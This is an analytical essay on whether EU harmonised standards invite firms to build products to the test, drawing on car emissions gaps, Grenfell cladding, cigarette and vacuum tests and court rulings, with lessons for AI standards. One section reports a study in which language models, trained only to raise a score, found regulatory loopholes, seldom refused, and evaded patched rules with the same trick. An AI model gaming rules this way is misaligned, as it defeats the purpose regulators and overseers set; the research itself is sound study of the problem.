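One alternative is to require procedures, which an authority can check without measuring alignment. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses an example in detail, Commitment 8 of the code. A provider must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing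 power. An inspector can compare these promises with the budget and interview the people named. If a future standard gave firms a presumption of compliance with such a duty, authorities could rebut it in the ordinary way.

That presumption should cover only the procedure, since a provider with a well-staffed risk department can still release a misaligned model. Even Commitment 8 goes beyond procedure by requiring providers to promote a healthy risk culture, which may be about as hard to measure as alignment.

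Waiting for a better measure also has drawbacks. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average time for producing a European standard at six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four. AI developers release new models much faster than that. Without a shared test, each developer can choose its own, and customers will struggle to compare the results.

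Opponents of the presumption can accept most of this, because they object to the legal effect and not to a shared test. The standards bodies could publish a test, and the Commission could withhold the citation until researchers had compared it with quite different methods. Firms would lose some legal certainty in the meantime. The Commission's proposal might have the opposite effect, since it would also allow interim outputs to support conformity. If these carried a presumption, firms could rely on a test before researchers had much chance to find its faults.

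Enforcement for general-purpose models has started without any presumption. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Office can now ask a provider why it thinks a model is under control, but may have little besides the provider's own tests to judge the answer against.

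## Do firms build to the test?

Regulators of cars and building materials have more evidence than the AI Office does of how products perform outside the test. Drivers know how much fuel they buy, and a cladding panel that did well in a laboratory may later be exposed to a real fire. Researchers can therefore compare test results with performance in use, and find out whether firms that design for a test also achieve the law's purpose.

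### Fraud, tuning and neglect

People who accuse a firm of building to the test can mean fraud, tuning or neglect. A firm commits fraud if it lies about a test, hides a bad result or, like Volkswagen, installs software that recognises the test. Tuning means changing the product, without lying, in ways that raise the score more than they improve everyday use. Cigarette makers did this with filter holes that let in air on a smoking machine but that smokers cover with their fingers. Neglect means making no effort on anything the test leaves out. For example, a vacuum cleaner manufacturer has little reason to care about suction with a full bag if the official test uses an empty one.

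Heavy fines can deter fraud, but a firm that tunes its product to the test has broken no rule, so the test has to change. To deal with neglect, a regulator must either test more things or look at how products perform after sale. An outsider who finds a gap between laboratory and everyday results usually can't tell from its size whether fraud, tuning or neglect caused it.

### Cleaner cars in the laboratory

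The EU adopted limits on the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars in 2009. Every manufacturer has to keep the average for the cars it sells below a target. The law is meant to reduce what cars emit in use, but it takes each car's emissions from a laboratory test. The test carries even more weight than a harmonised standard, because no authority can rebut the laboratory figure with evidence from the road.

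A litre of petrol always releases about the same amount of CO2, so a car's emissions can be worked out from the fuel it used and the distance it travelled. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, calculated emissions from records of millions of petrol station visits and compared them with the official ratings. Before 2007, no European policy depended on those ratings, but EU limits and national taxes then began to reward low ones.

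The gap was small in cars from before the change. But cars of the 2014 model year used over 50% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, according to *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies*, a shorter account of the research, published by the Cato Institute. About 65% of the improvement measured in laboratories since the policy began did not occur on the road. Across Europe, the missing emissions reductions were worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, at $40 of damage per ton of CO2.

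Heavier traffic or faster driving is unlikely to explain why the gap grew from one model year to the next, because either would affect old and new models alike. The gap also grew by similar amounts at all the manufacturers. Fraud is therefore unlikely to explain most of it, since every company would have had to cheat to about the same extent. Loose test rules that any competent engineer could exploit seem more plausible.

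Data from a different set of drivers support much the same conclusion. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, uses fuel logs that motorists post on a German website. ICCT (2024) found that the official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars fell from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre between 2009 and 2022, after converting the later figure to the scale of the older test. On the road, emissions fell only from 172 to 162. The official figure dropped by 28 grams and the real one by 10, so nearly two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

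Customers didn't stop this, and they may have had little reason to. A flattering rating hides part of a car's fuel costs from the buyer, but it also spares the manufacturer the expense of real improvements, and some of that saving reaches the buyer as a lower price. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers came out ahead under a wide range of assumptions, even when the rating had fooled them. People who suffer from climate change lost out. An employer who buys recruitment software may be in a similar position to the car buyer, since the software's mistakes mostly harm rejected applicants. In such markets, customers are probably less likely to punish a weak product than some defenders of standards expect.

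### A better test and a bad assumption

In 2017 the EU began to replace the old laboratory test with a more realistic one. In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) found that the gap in the German logs grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to 37% for those registered in 2016. Under the new test it was about 8% in 2018, so changing the test narrowed the gap considerably.

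The gap has since grown again, though researchers disagree about when this started. ICCT reports that it has grown since 2018. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) found in fuel-card records that the gap for petrol and diesel cars shrank until 2022 and has widened since.

Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance, so the EU no longer depends on volunteers for this data. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars. The table shows how far average emissions on the road exceeded the official figure.

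| Year of registration | Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

A plug-in hybrid has an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. Its official emissions rating depends on the utility factor, the assumed share of driving that is electric. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on its battery. With a utility factor of 80%, its rating is 30 grams. If its owner seldom plugs it in and only 20% of its driving is electric, it emits an average of 120 grams. Díaz and colleagues attribute most of the gap between official and actual emissions to the utility factor.

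The newest readings, which the European Environment Agency gathered from 9.9 million cars and vans, are worse. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* compares meter readings from 220,000 plug-in hybrids with their test ratings. Those registered in 2023 emitted 138 grams per kilometre on the road and 28 in the test. For those registered in 2024, the test figure fell to 24 while road emissions rose to 145. Transport & Environment campaigns against plug-in hybrids, but the readings are official.

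The behaviour behind this gap is closest to neglect, since it did not require anyone to lie or carmakers to tune anything. A manufacturer gets credit for the battery whether or not the owner charges it, so it gains little under the CO2 rules from making charging more convenient. Whoever chose such a generous utility factor is also partly to blame, as critics of standards committees would expect.

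The European Commission had planned to correct the factor on 29 November 2026. The day before, it proposed waiting until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). It argued that manufacturers needed some short-term flexibility and that the proposal would give them a reason to build cars with longer ranges. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. The Commission also has until 31 December 2026 to set out how it could use the meters to adjust each manufacturer's average from 2030, according to the European Environment Agency's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans*. The meters have made the gap very hard to deny, but closing it still takes a political decision, and carmakers lobbied against correcting the factor.

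### Why battery cars delivered

The same law also produced a large real improvement. Díaz and colleagues estimate that new cars' average emissions on the road fell by 15% between 2018 and 2023, while the official average fell by 28%. More than half of the official reduction was therefore real, and nearly all of the real reduction came from battery-electric cars. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16% but the road average fell by only 1%.

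Petrol and battery cars make an unusually good comparison because the same manufacturers faced the same law in the same years. They could lower a petrol car's laboratory result in ways that did little to reduce its emissions on the road. A battery car has no exhaust pipe, so its exhaust emissions are zero both in the laboratory and on the road, whatever its maker's motives. In the earlier model of a firm with two kinds of effort, g, the gain from test-only effort, was evidently high for petrol cars and close to zero for battery cars. Firms built to the test in both cases, and with battery cars this was enough to reduce exhaust emissions on the road.

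Subsidies and cheaper batteries presumably helped to sell these cars too, so the CO2 limits were only part of the cause. The limits also exclude emissions from power stations and battery factories, so the climate benefit is smaller than the exhaust figures suggest. Still, the defenders of standards are right that a firm aiming only at the measure can do much of what legislators wanted.

Enforcement may also matter. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) found that the gap grew most in the EU and comparatively little in the United States between 2001 and 2014, among the markets it examined. It attributes the smaller American increase to penalties for manufacturers that misstate fuel economy. The EU had no central authority that could order recalls or impose fines. This fits the model, in which a higher expected penalty leads to more real effort. But countries also differ in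 their tests and cars, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between petrol and battery cars.

Some clauses in an AI standard could be hard to game. If a standard requires that an operator can stop a recruitment system from sending rejections, a provider will struggle to comply without building a working stop button. An accuracy score on a set of past applications is easier to game, like a petrol car's rating, because the provider can raise it by fitting the software closely to that set.

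### What Arconic tested and what it sold

The cladding on Grenfell Tower involved fraud, whereas most of the car gap was probably legal. Fire spread up the outside of this London block in June 2017 and killed 72 people (BBC, *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*). The building regulations required the external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, a broad duty much like an essential requirement in EU law. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of its final report, describes how manufacturers used fire tests and certificates to persuade builders that their products were suitable.

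The cladding panels, made by Arconic, consisted of three millimetres of polyethylene between two thin sheets of aluminium. Fabricators either riveted the panels flat to a frame or folded them into trays, called cassettes, which hung on hidden rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms in the same way. The riveted panel achieved class B, a fairly good rating. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off too much heat, and could not rate it class B.

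Arconic dismissed the cassette result as a fluke, did not repeat the test, and told customers that the product was class B in either form. The panels fell short of class B in every later test Arconic ran before the fire at Grenfell Tower, which had cassette panels. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that by 2011 the company knew very well that the first failure was not a fluke.

Even the good result was doubtful. Claude Wehrle, an Arconic employee who handled the certification, wrote in a 2016 internal email that the company had got its class B by "arranging" the system to pass. The inquiry could not establish what he meant. The laboratory had left an air gap of at least 50 millimetres behind the panel, while later tests used a more realistic 20 millimetres. A favourable test setup alone might count as tuning, but Arconic also hid the failed test, which was fraud in the ordinary sense of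 the word. The inquiry found that the company had acted deliberately and dishonestly.

### How the certifier missed it

The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certification body, could have caught the problem. Arconic persuaded it to certify the panel as a general product, without tying the certificate to one method of fixing. But the European fire test applies to a panel in the form builders will use, so nobody could have run it on the flat sheet that left the factory. The certificate still described the fire performance of both forms.

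In May 2007 a BBA project manager asked for fire data on the standard panel, and Wehrle sent him only the result for riveted panels. According to the laboratory's report, class B applied only to riveted panels. The BBA did not ask about cassette panels and issued the certificate in January 2008. Six years later Arconic gave a copy of the certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower, which passed it to the main contractor and the architects. The inquiry called the BBA's approach fundamentally unsound.

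One BBA manager told the inquiry that the client decided what the BBA assessed, and that the BBA would not object without good reason. An AI provider will have some of the same freedom, because it can choose to follow only parts of a standard. A customer who sees a certificate may then make the contractor's mistake and assume that it covers the product they are buying.

The insulation makers behaved no better. Celotex made the insulation behind most of the panels. In 2014 it had passed a full-scale wall test with fire-resistant boards in the wall that its marketing did not mention. Its competitor Kingspan supplied only a small amount of the tower's insulation, but the inquiry examined it because the way it had tested and marketed its K15 product had encouraged unethical practices among suppliers for high-rise buildings.

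These firms came under scrutiny because of a disaster, so their conduct reveals little about how common fraud is. It does show that an independent measurement can exist for years without helping anyone. Arconic had the failed cassette test in its files from early 2005. Claude Schmidt, who gave evidence for the company, accepted that the result would probably have stayed secret without the fire. Even after the fire, police had to obtain European investigation orders to get company documents. An AI developer may likewise have internal results that nobody else has seen.

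### Whether AI raises the pressure

Both cases depended on people with the time and skill to find out what a test would reward. AI might greatly reduce the time and skill required. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration, to see whether a language model trained only to raise its score would discover loopholes.

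For 32 of these systems, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that authorities had later made to close loopholes. They told the model the old rules, its role and how they would score the outcome, but did not ask it to find loopholes. The model wrote plans, and a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out the consequences and gave a score. Training made high-scoring plans more likely. When a plan succeeded through a loophole, the researchers' system added a rule against it, and later plans that broke the new rule earned nothing.

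The removed amendments served as an answer key. By the end, the model had rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, and 91% of its strategies matched a historical loophole. Four other open models found between 46% and 52%. In the 40 invented rule systems, the main model found about 52% of the planted loopholes.

Training explains less of this result than the headline figure suggests. When Liu and colleagues sampled the same number of plans from the same model without training it, it found 54% of the historical loopholes, with a precision of 84%. In the systems set in fictional worlds, the untrained model found 61% of the loopholes and the trained one 52%. The model may have already known many of the historical loopholes, which had been public for years, but that cannot explain its results in the fictional systems. This is a concern for regulators because a firm could find loopholes by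 repeatedly asking an ordinary model for high-scoring plans, without training it.

The usual safeguards made little difference. The model often refused when the researchers asked it outright for loopholes, but almost never when they asked it to maximise a score. When they showed it the loopholes it had found during training, it recognised only 37% as exploitative. Making the scoring penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found.

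How far these rates carry over to real firms is uncertain, and none of them comes from a firm preparing a product for a laboratory test. Gemini both simulated the consequences and judged whether a strategy matched a historical loophole. Its judgements agreed with the final human verdict in 93 of 100 sampled cases, but the sample covered only the matching, not the simulated consequences. The simulated institutions were also much simpler than real ones, with no inspector who might become suspicious. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measurement of economic damage. But they tested fairly small open models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably find more loopholes.

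In the model of the firm, AI's effect on the compliance gap depends on which kind of effort it makes cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of test-only effort to a quarter, this has the same effect as doubling g. With an expected penalty of k = 4, raising g from 1 to 2 lowers real effort from 7 to 5.2. But AI can also help engineers improve the product. If it halves the cost of both kinds of effort, real effort rises from 7 to 9, because meeting the duty becomes cheaper while the penalty stays the same. With no penalty, real effort stays at 5. SocioHack provides evidence about only one of the two kinds of effort.

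Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators use the same method to search a rule for loopholes before it takes effect, with human experts checking whatever the model proposes. The committee writing the AI standards could do this with its drafts and would probably find some clauses that are too easy to satisfy. Fixing them one at a time may not be enough. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical systems, the model kept finding loopholes to the end, and some of its later plans followed the wording of the new rules but used the same trick as before.

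## When the standard and the facts disagree, which prevails in law?

In principle, evidence from outside a standard's test can show that a product that passed the test still falls short of the legal duty. If this worked reliably, a firm would gain little by tuning its product to the test. Whether it works depends largely on who may bring the evidence and whether legislators allowed for it. Judges have reached quite different answers in cases about lawnmowers, cigarettes, vacuum cleaners and crushed rock.

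### Who can look past the standard

Suppose recruitment software meets every clause of a cited accuracy standard, but a university study finds that it rejects qualified women far more often than qualified men. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority with good reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must check it against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the authority orders the provider to correct it or take it off the market, and can ban it if the provider does nothing. The authority must also tell the Commission and the other member states why the system failed, and one of the causes listed in Article 79 is a shortcoming in a harmonised standard.

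The authority might instead conclude that the software complies with the Act but is still harmful. Under Article 82, it can then order the provider to remove the risk. It doesn't have to prove a breach, so following the standard is no defence. In principle, this is the Act's best safeguard against Goodhart's law, though the authority must still show that the risk exists.

Action against one provider leaves a faulty standard in place for all the others. The remedy is a formal objection under Article 11 of the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation. If the Commission responds by restricting the standard, it stays in use, but particular clauses give no presumption of conformity.

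| Route | Who can use it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 79 of the AI Act | Market surveillance authority | The system presents a risk and breaches the Act |
| Article 82 of the AI Act | Market surveillance authority | A high-risk system complies but still presents a risk |
| Formal objection | Member state or European Parliament | The standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements |
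| Citation with a restriction | European Commission | Part of the standard is unsuitable |
| Court action against a citation | Member states, EU institutions and, under strict conditions, people or firms it directly affects | The Commission acted unlawfully |
| Contract claim | Buyer | The product is not what the contract or national sales law requires |
| Product liability claim | Injured person | A defect caused the damage |

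The women the software rejected can complain to the authority, but they cannot lodge a formal objection. They would also struggle to show that a citation affects them directly enough to challenge it in court. Most outsiders therefore have to persuade an official to look beyond compliance with the standard.

### A lawnmower keeps its presumption

The dispute in *GGP Italy v Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2017) began in 2013, when Latvia's consumer protection authority obtained electric lawnmowers made by the Italian firm GGP. EU machinery law required guards to be "at an adequate distance from the danger zone". A Slovenian institute measured 87 millimetres between the blade and the rear wall of the casing. The 2010 edition of the relevant standard required at least 120 millimetres, so the institute concluded that the mower breached the law. The distributor withdrew it from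 sale, and in 2015 the Commission declared Latvia's action justified.

GGP had followed the 2006 edition, which set no minimum distance. The court found that this edition gave a presumption of conformity until 31 August 2013, when GGP stopped making the mower. It annulled the Commission's decision. In a new decision, the European Commission (2018) accepted that Latvia's measure was not justified.

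People who say that authorities can rebut the presumption sometimes have this sort of case in mind, but here the presumption held. The court said that the authorities could have acted against a mower that met the old standard if they had proved that it breached the essential requirements. They had proved only that it failed a newer standard. Latvia had a fair point that the newer edition represented the state of the art, but 120 millimetres was still the committee's figure. An inspector could have used a dummy foot to test whether 87 millimetres was adequate.

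Critics of harmonised standards expect firms to substitute the standard for the duty. In this case the regulators did the same, even though the property was easy to measure independently. The Commission's final decision came more than five years after the inspection.

### Cigarettes with holes in the filter

EU law limits the smoke from each cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. Laboratories measure these amounts by smoking cigarettes in a machine, using prescribed methods written by the standards body ISO. These methods leave open the filter holes that smokers cover, so air dilutes the smoke in the machine.

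In 2018 the Dutch public health institute RIVM published tests of 100 cigarette brands using a method called Canadian Intense, which blocks the holes. Every brand produced at least twice the levels its manufacturer had declared, and some cigarettes produced more than 20 times those levels. RIVM then tested all the filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands with a similar World Health Organization (WHO) method, which also takes larger and more frequent puffs. RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?*, published in July 2023, reports the results.

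| Substance | Legal limit per cigarette | WHO result compared with the declared ISO result | Brands within the limit under the WHO method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar | 10 mg | 1.7 to 17 times as high | None |
| Nicotine | 1 mg | 1.2 to 11 times as high | Three |
| Carbon monoxide | 10 mg | 2 to 15 times as high | None |

RIVM had allowed for measurement error by counting a brand as within the limit for tar if it produced up to 12 milligrams.

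The ISO method also exaggerates the differences between brands. The declared tar figures were 10 milligrams for Marlboro Red and 1 for Marlboro Prime, but with the filter holes blocked, RIVM measured 28 and 17. A smoker who switched from Red to Prime expecting 90% less tar might get only about 40% less.

A limit should arguably be read together with its test method. Legislators who chose a more intense method might have set a higher limit, so 28 milligrams under the WHO method does not prove that they meant to ban Marlboro Red. The declared figures are still not a reliable guide to what people inhale, and RIVM wants the WHO method written into the law because it is closer to how people smoke.

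### What the judges did with the measurements

In 2018 the Dutch campaign group Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation and 14 other organisations asked the country's product safety authority to enforce the limits for cigarettes as people actually smoke them. The authority refused on 20 September, according to the Rotterdam District Court, which heard the challenge and put questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

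On 22 February 2022, the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the tobacco directive. The Court's press release, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), explains that the directive refers to the ISO methods in mandatory terms and mentions no others. The judges disregarded studies of the method published after legislators adopted the directive in April 2014, because later evidence could not make it invalid. It also did not matter that the tobacco industry had helped to write the ISO standards.

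The foundation could still challenge the ISO method because the EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal. The standards therefore bound tobacco firms, which could get them from national standards bodies, but not the general public. If the standards did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court had to look for a method suited to cigarettes "consumed as intended" and to a high level of health protection. The Rotterdam court then found for the foundation on this point, because the ISO method took too little account of the holes that smokers cover.

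The authority appealed, as did companies belonging to Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco, according to the list of parties in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026). On 21 April 2026 the Grand Chamber ruled that the foundation could not rely on another method to have cigarettes withdrawn. The Court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that this was because everyone in the case had in fact been able to read the official ISO standards. The case then went back to a Dutch appeals tribunal for a final decision.

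TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), on the foundation's own website, quotes the foundation's chair, Wanda de Kanter, calling the ruling "incomprehensible and unjust". It also reports that the Dutch authority and the health ministry agree in principle that the ISO method is inadequate. The law still gave precedence to the ISO result, even though RIVM had measured the gap twice and, if that report is right, the campaigners and the regulator largely agreed on the facts.

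The tobacco directive is stricter than a presumption of conformity because it requires laboratories to use the ISO methods, whereas an authority that doubts a product made to a harmonised standard may prove the breach in another way. The cigarette rulings therefore do not mean that an AI provider will always win by passing the standard's test. They are a reason not to write a particular AI benchmark into legislation, where later evidence could not displace it until legislators acted. The foundation now hopes for a revision of the tobacco directive.

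### Free access to the standards

Outsiders can hardly challenge a standard they cannot read. The lawyer Storesund reports that in March 2024 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, won free access in court to four harmonised standards that the Commission had refused to give them. The court reasoned that citizens may need to read a standard to check whether a product complies with the law (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

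The 2026 cigarette ruling goes further for international standards that an EU directive makes compulsory. It requires access to be free of charge and open to everyone without discrimination, and the EU must pay for it. CEN and CENELEC welcomed the judgment and pointed out that it did not affect their copyright protection.

Access to a standard helps a consumer group check a product against it, but does not give the group a right to bring other evidence if the standard is poor. In the cigarette case, access counted against the foundation. TabakNee suggests that people who have not seen the ISO standards might have more success, but that argument will probably no longer work if the EU makes the standards freely available.

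### Vacuum cleaners tested empty

The British manufacturer Dyson had more success challenging an official test. An EU directive required energy labels to show customers how much energy a product consumes "during use". In 2013 the Commission adopted a regulation for vacuum cleaners that based the label on tests with an empty dust receptacle. Dyson, which sells bagless cleaners, argued that this misled customers because many rival machines lose performance as they fill with dust.

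Dyson lost at first but won on appeal, and the case went back to the General Court, which annulled the whole regulation in November 2018. *General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) explains that the Commission had to choose a test as close as possible to actual conditions of use, so the test had to include some dust in the receptacle.

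Both Dyson and the foundation complained that a test did not match real use. Dyson won because the legislators had promised information about energy consumption during use, and the Commission had no power to depart from that. In the foundation's case, the legislators had chosen the ISO methods themselves, in the same directive that set the tobacco limits. A court can strike down a lower rule for contradicting a higher one, but it has far less room to overrule the legislature's own choice of method.

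A cited AI standard ranks below the AI Act, so it is in the same position as the test Dyson challenged. The General Court confirmed in the lawnmower case that the Commission's decision to cite a standard can be challenged. But Dyson could rely on the specific phrase "during use", and it would be harder to show that a test contradicts a duty to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

### Repeatable or realistic

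The Commission had the cleaners tested empty because a label is useful only if different laboratories get the same result for the same machine. Dyson later sought €176.1 million in damages and lost. The General Court of the European Union's judgment in *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021) contains a detailed account of the Commission's defence of empty testing.

A European standard already described a test with dust. The laboratory fed test dust into the vacuum cleaner until its "full" indicator came on, the pressure inside dropped by 40%, or the amount of dust reached 100 grams per litre of usable space. It then measured how well the cleaner picked up dust. The Commission objected that the feeding would stop at different points for different machines.

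Two vacuum cleaners might each hold two litres of dust. One has no indicator and keeps its suction, so the laboratory adds 200 grams before measuring it. The other's indicator comes on at 60 grams, so the laboratory measures it at that point. Because the loads are so different, a customer who compares the scores may be misled. A more realistic test can also introduce a new way to cheat or tune, since the second manufacturer could set its indicator to come on early and have the laboratory measure a nearly empty machine.

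Real use varies, but to make a test repeatable, a committee has to fix the dust, the floor and the stopping point, and each fixed condition gives firms something to design for. Leaving the conditions open makes the test harder to prepare for, but two laboratories may then get different results. The Commission had seen part of this problem in 2004, when it asked for a test that vacuum cleaners could not be programmed to recognise. In 2012, experts were still worried that future machines might alter their electricity use during dust tests.

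Dyson replied that the Commission already tested ovens and washing machines under load and used the same dust method in a separate regulation on vacuum cleaner design. The judges thought the dust method could show how one cleaner's performance changes as it fills, but was less suitable for comparing models. The General Court had annulled the label in 2018 because testing cleaners empty was unrealistic, without deciding whether any dust test was repeatable enough.

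A test can be made more realistic without becoming much less repeatable. The WHO's smoking method is also a fixed machine procedure that laboratories can repeat, but it uses more realistic conditions, with bigger puffs and the filter's ventilation holes covered. This is a good reason to ask for the laboratory data when an industry defends a poor test by saying that a better one would be unreliable.

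In the Dyson case, the Commission restricted its 2014 citation of the vacuum cleaner standard by leaving out the section with the dust test. Restrictions are meant to stop firms relying on the weak parts of a standard, but this one removed the more realistic test because the Commission doubted that laboratories could repeat it.

### Cracked floors in Dublin

Private buyers are freer than public authorities to disregard a standard. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a dispute over a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, built on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. After the building was finished, cracks in its floors and ceilings made it unusable. James Elliott Construction spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt.

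An Irish court found that rock supplied by Irish Asphalt contained pyrite, which had damaged a building. Tests on rock dug out from under the floors showed more sulphur than the European standard allowed. The case raised the question of whether the buyer could prove a breach only with the tests named in the standard, carried out when the rock was made or supplied. The Court of Justice said that the standard did not bind the Irish court on either the method or the timing of tests. Judges in a contract dispute could use later tests if national rules of evidence allowed it.

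The Irish Supreme Court had also asked about rock that does meet the standard. Irish sales law required goods to be of "merchantable quality", meaning fit for their usual purpose, and the supplier might have argued that a product made to a harmonised standard must be presumed fit. The Court of Justice rejected this. The presumption exists to let a product circulate freely in the EU, and it does not settle whether the seller has fulfilled the contract.

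In the same judgment, the court was much stricter with governments. Member states may not impose extra requirements on a product that meets the standard, and the court cited a 2014 case that Germany had lost for doing so with construction products. A Dublin builder could therefore sue over a product after it failed, even though a German ministry could not require an additional test before builders used it.

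A hospital that buys AI software can specify its own test in the contract, and a supplier that fails the test cannot defend itself by saying that it followed a harmonised standard. But the patients and job applicants whom the software affects usually have no contract with the supplier, so they cannot set such a test.

### Liability after an injury

People without a contract may be able to sue under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts take safety rules into account, but following a voluntary standard does not in itself exempt the manufacturer from liability.

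A manufacturer has a defence if a defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. Complying with a harmonised standard probably does not qualify, because the manufacturer was free to meet the duty in another way.

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive helps claimants in two ways that matter for AI. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an unfavourable test result like the one Arconic kept in its files. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

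These liability rules cover injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. They do not compensate a woman whose only loss is a job she lost because of discriminatory software, although discrimination law may. Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded that defence. The defence could protect manufacturers broadly when the defect concerns a property that nobody can yet measure, such as alignment.

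### How often anyone uses these routes

The European Commission's *Notification system*, a web page, lists 43 formal objections between June 2013 and December 2025, an average of between three and four a year. Ten of them, all against standards for construction products, appeared on a single day in December 2015. None concerned an AI standard, which is unsurprising because the first citation of one came only in October 2026.

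Objections can also leave a dispute unresolved for years. The list shows one objection in 2015 to a standard for the rock used in concrete, and another in 2025 to the same edition. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) calls the objection system "too long, cumbersome and inefficient". It also notes that most cited standards are more than five years old, so slow correction matters even for standards that were good when the Commission cited them.

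Legal intervention is far more common before citation. The Commission received 1,009 new standards, amendments and corrections from 2018 to 2020, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 from 2016 to 2020* (2022). By December 2021 it had cited 576 and refused 371, with the rest still undecided. The refusals from those three years of submissions were more than eight times the number of documents that drew formal objections in over twelve years.

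Its consultants gave a positive verdict in only about 28% of their assessments, mainly because drafts did not fit EU law. They assess each standard two to four times and drafters can fix problems in between, so the low figure overstates the problem. Still, defenders can fairly say that a good deal of bad drafting never acquires legal force. But the consultants judge the text before firms have had years to learn how to exploit it.

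There is no comparable count of authorities that have rebutted the presumption for a particular product. The lawnmower case suggests that rebuttal is difficult, but it is little evidence of how often anyone tries, because a firm may quietly withdraw a product, as GGP's distributor did, before any court hears of it. There is no record of rebuttals under the AI Act, because most of its high-risk duties do not apply yet.

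### Arguing from the text alone

Some of these routes work without an independent measurement. The judges in the Dyson case compared the words "during use" with a test on an empty machine and saw that the two did not match. They did not need to know how much energy a vacuum cleaner with dust in it uses.

A standard that consists of procedures can fail in the same way. RAJ Devices' *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards* reports that the Commission objected to 11 standards for medical devices and diagnostic tests, including EN ISO 14971, which sets out how manufacturers should manage risk. The Commission wanted the standards changed or no longer cited in companies' technical files. An official can find a missing step by comparing a risk procedure with the law, without testing any devices. Somebody could check the AI risk standard, prEN 18228, in the same way once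 it is finished.

This only catches faults that are visible on paper. If a test of AI systems looks sensible and matches the wording of the Act, a challenger needs evidence that systems which pass it still fail in use. RIVM could supply such evidence for cigarettes, and a builder in Dublin could get it by digging up the floor. Where the standard provides the only measure of a property, an authority might still act under Article 82 after a serious incident, or an injured person might persuade a court that a defect was likely. Without an incident, the authority would have to convince a judge that a system was a risk even though it had passed every available test.

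## Does a second, independent measurement narrow the gap?

A court can weigh outside evidence only if somebody has collected it. Researchers can also study directly whether firms behave better when they know that somebody will collect it. The best evidence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. A private firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the water and air, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many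 auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change how audits worked at about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, choosing the plants at random. For two years, each of these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose figures came closest to these back-checks earned more.

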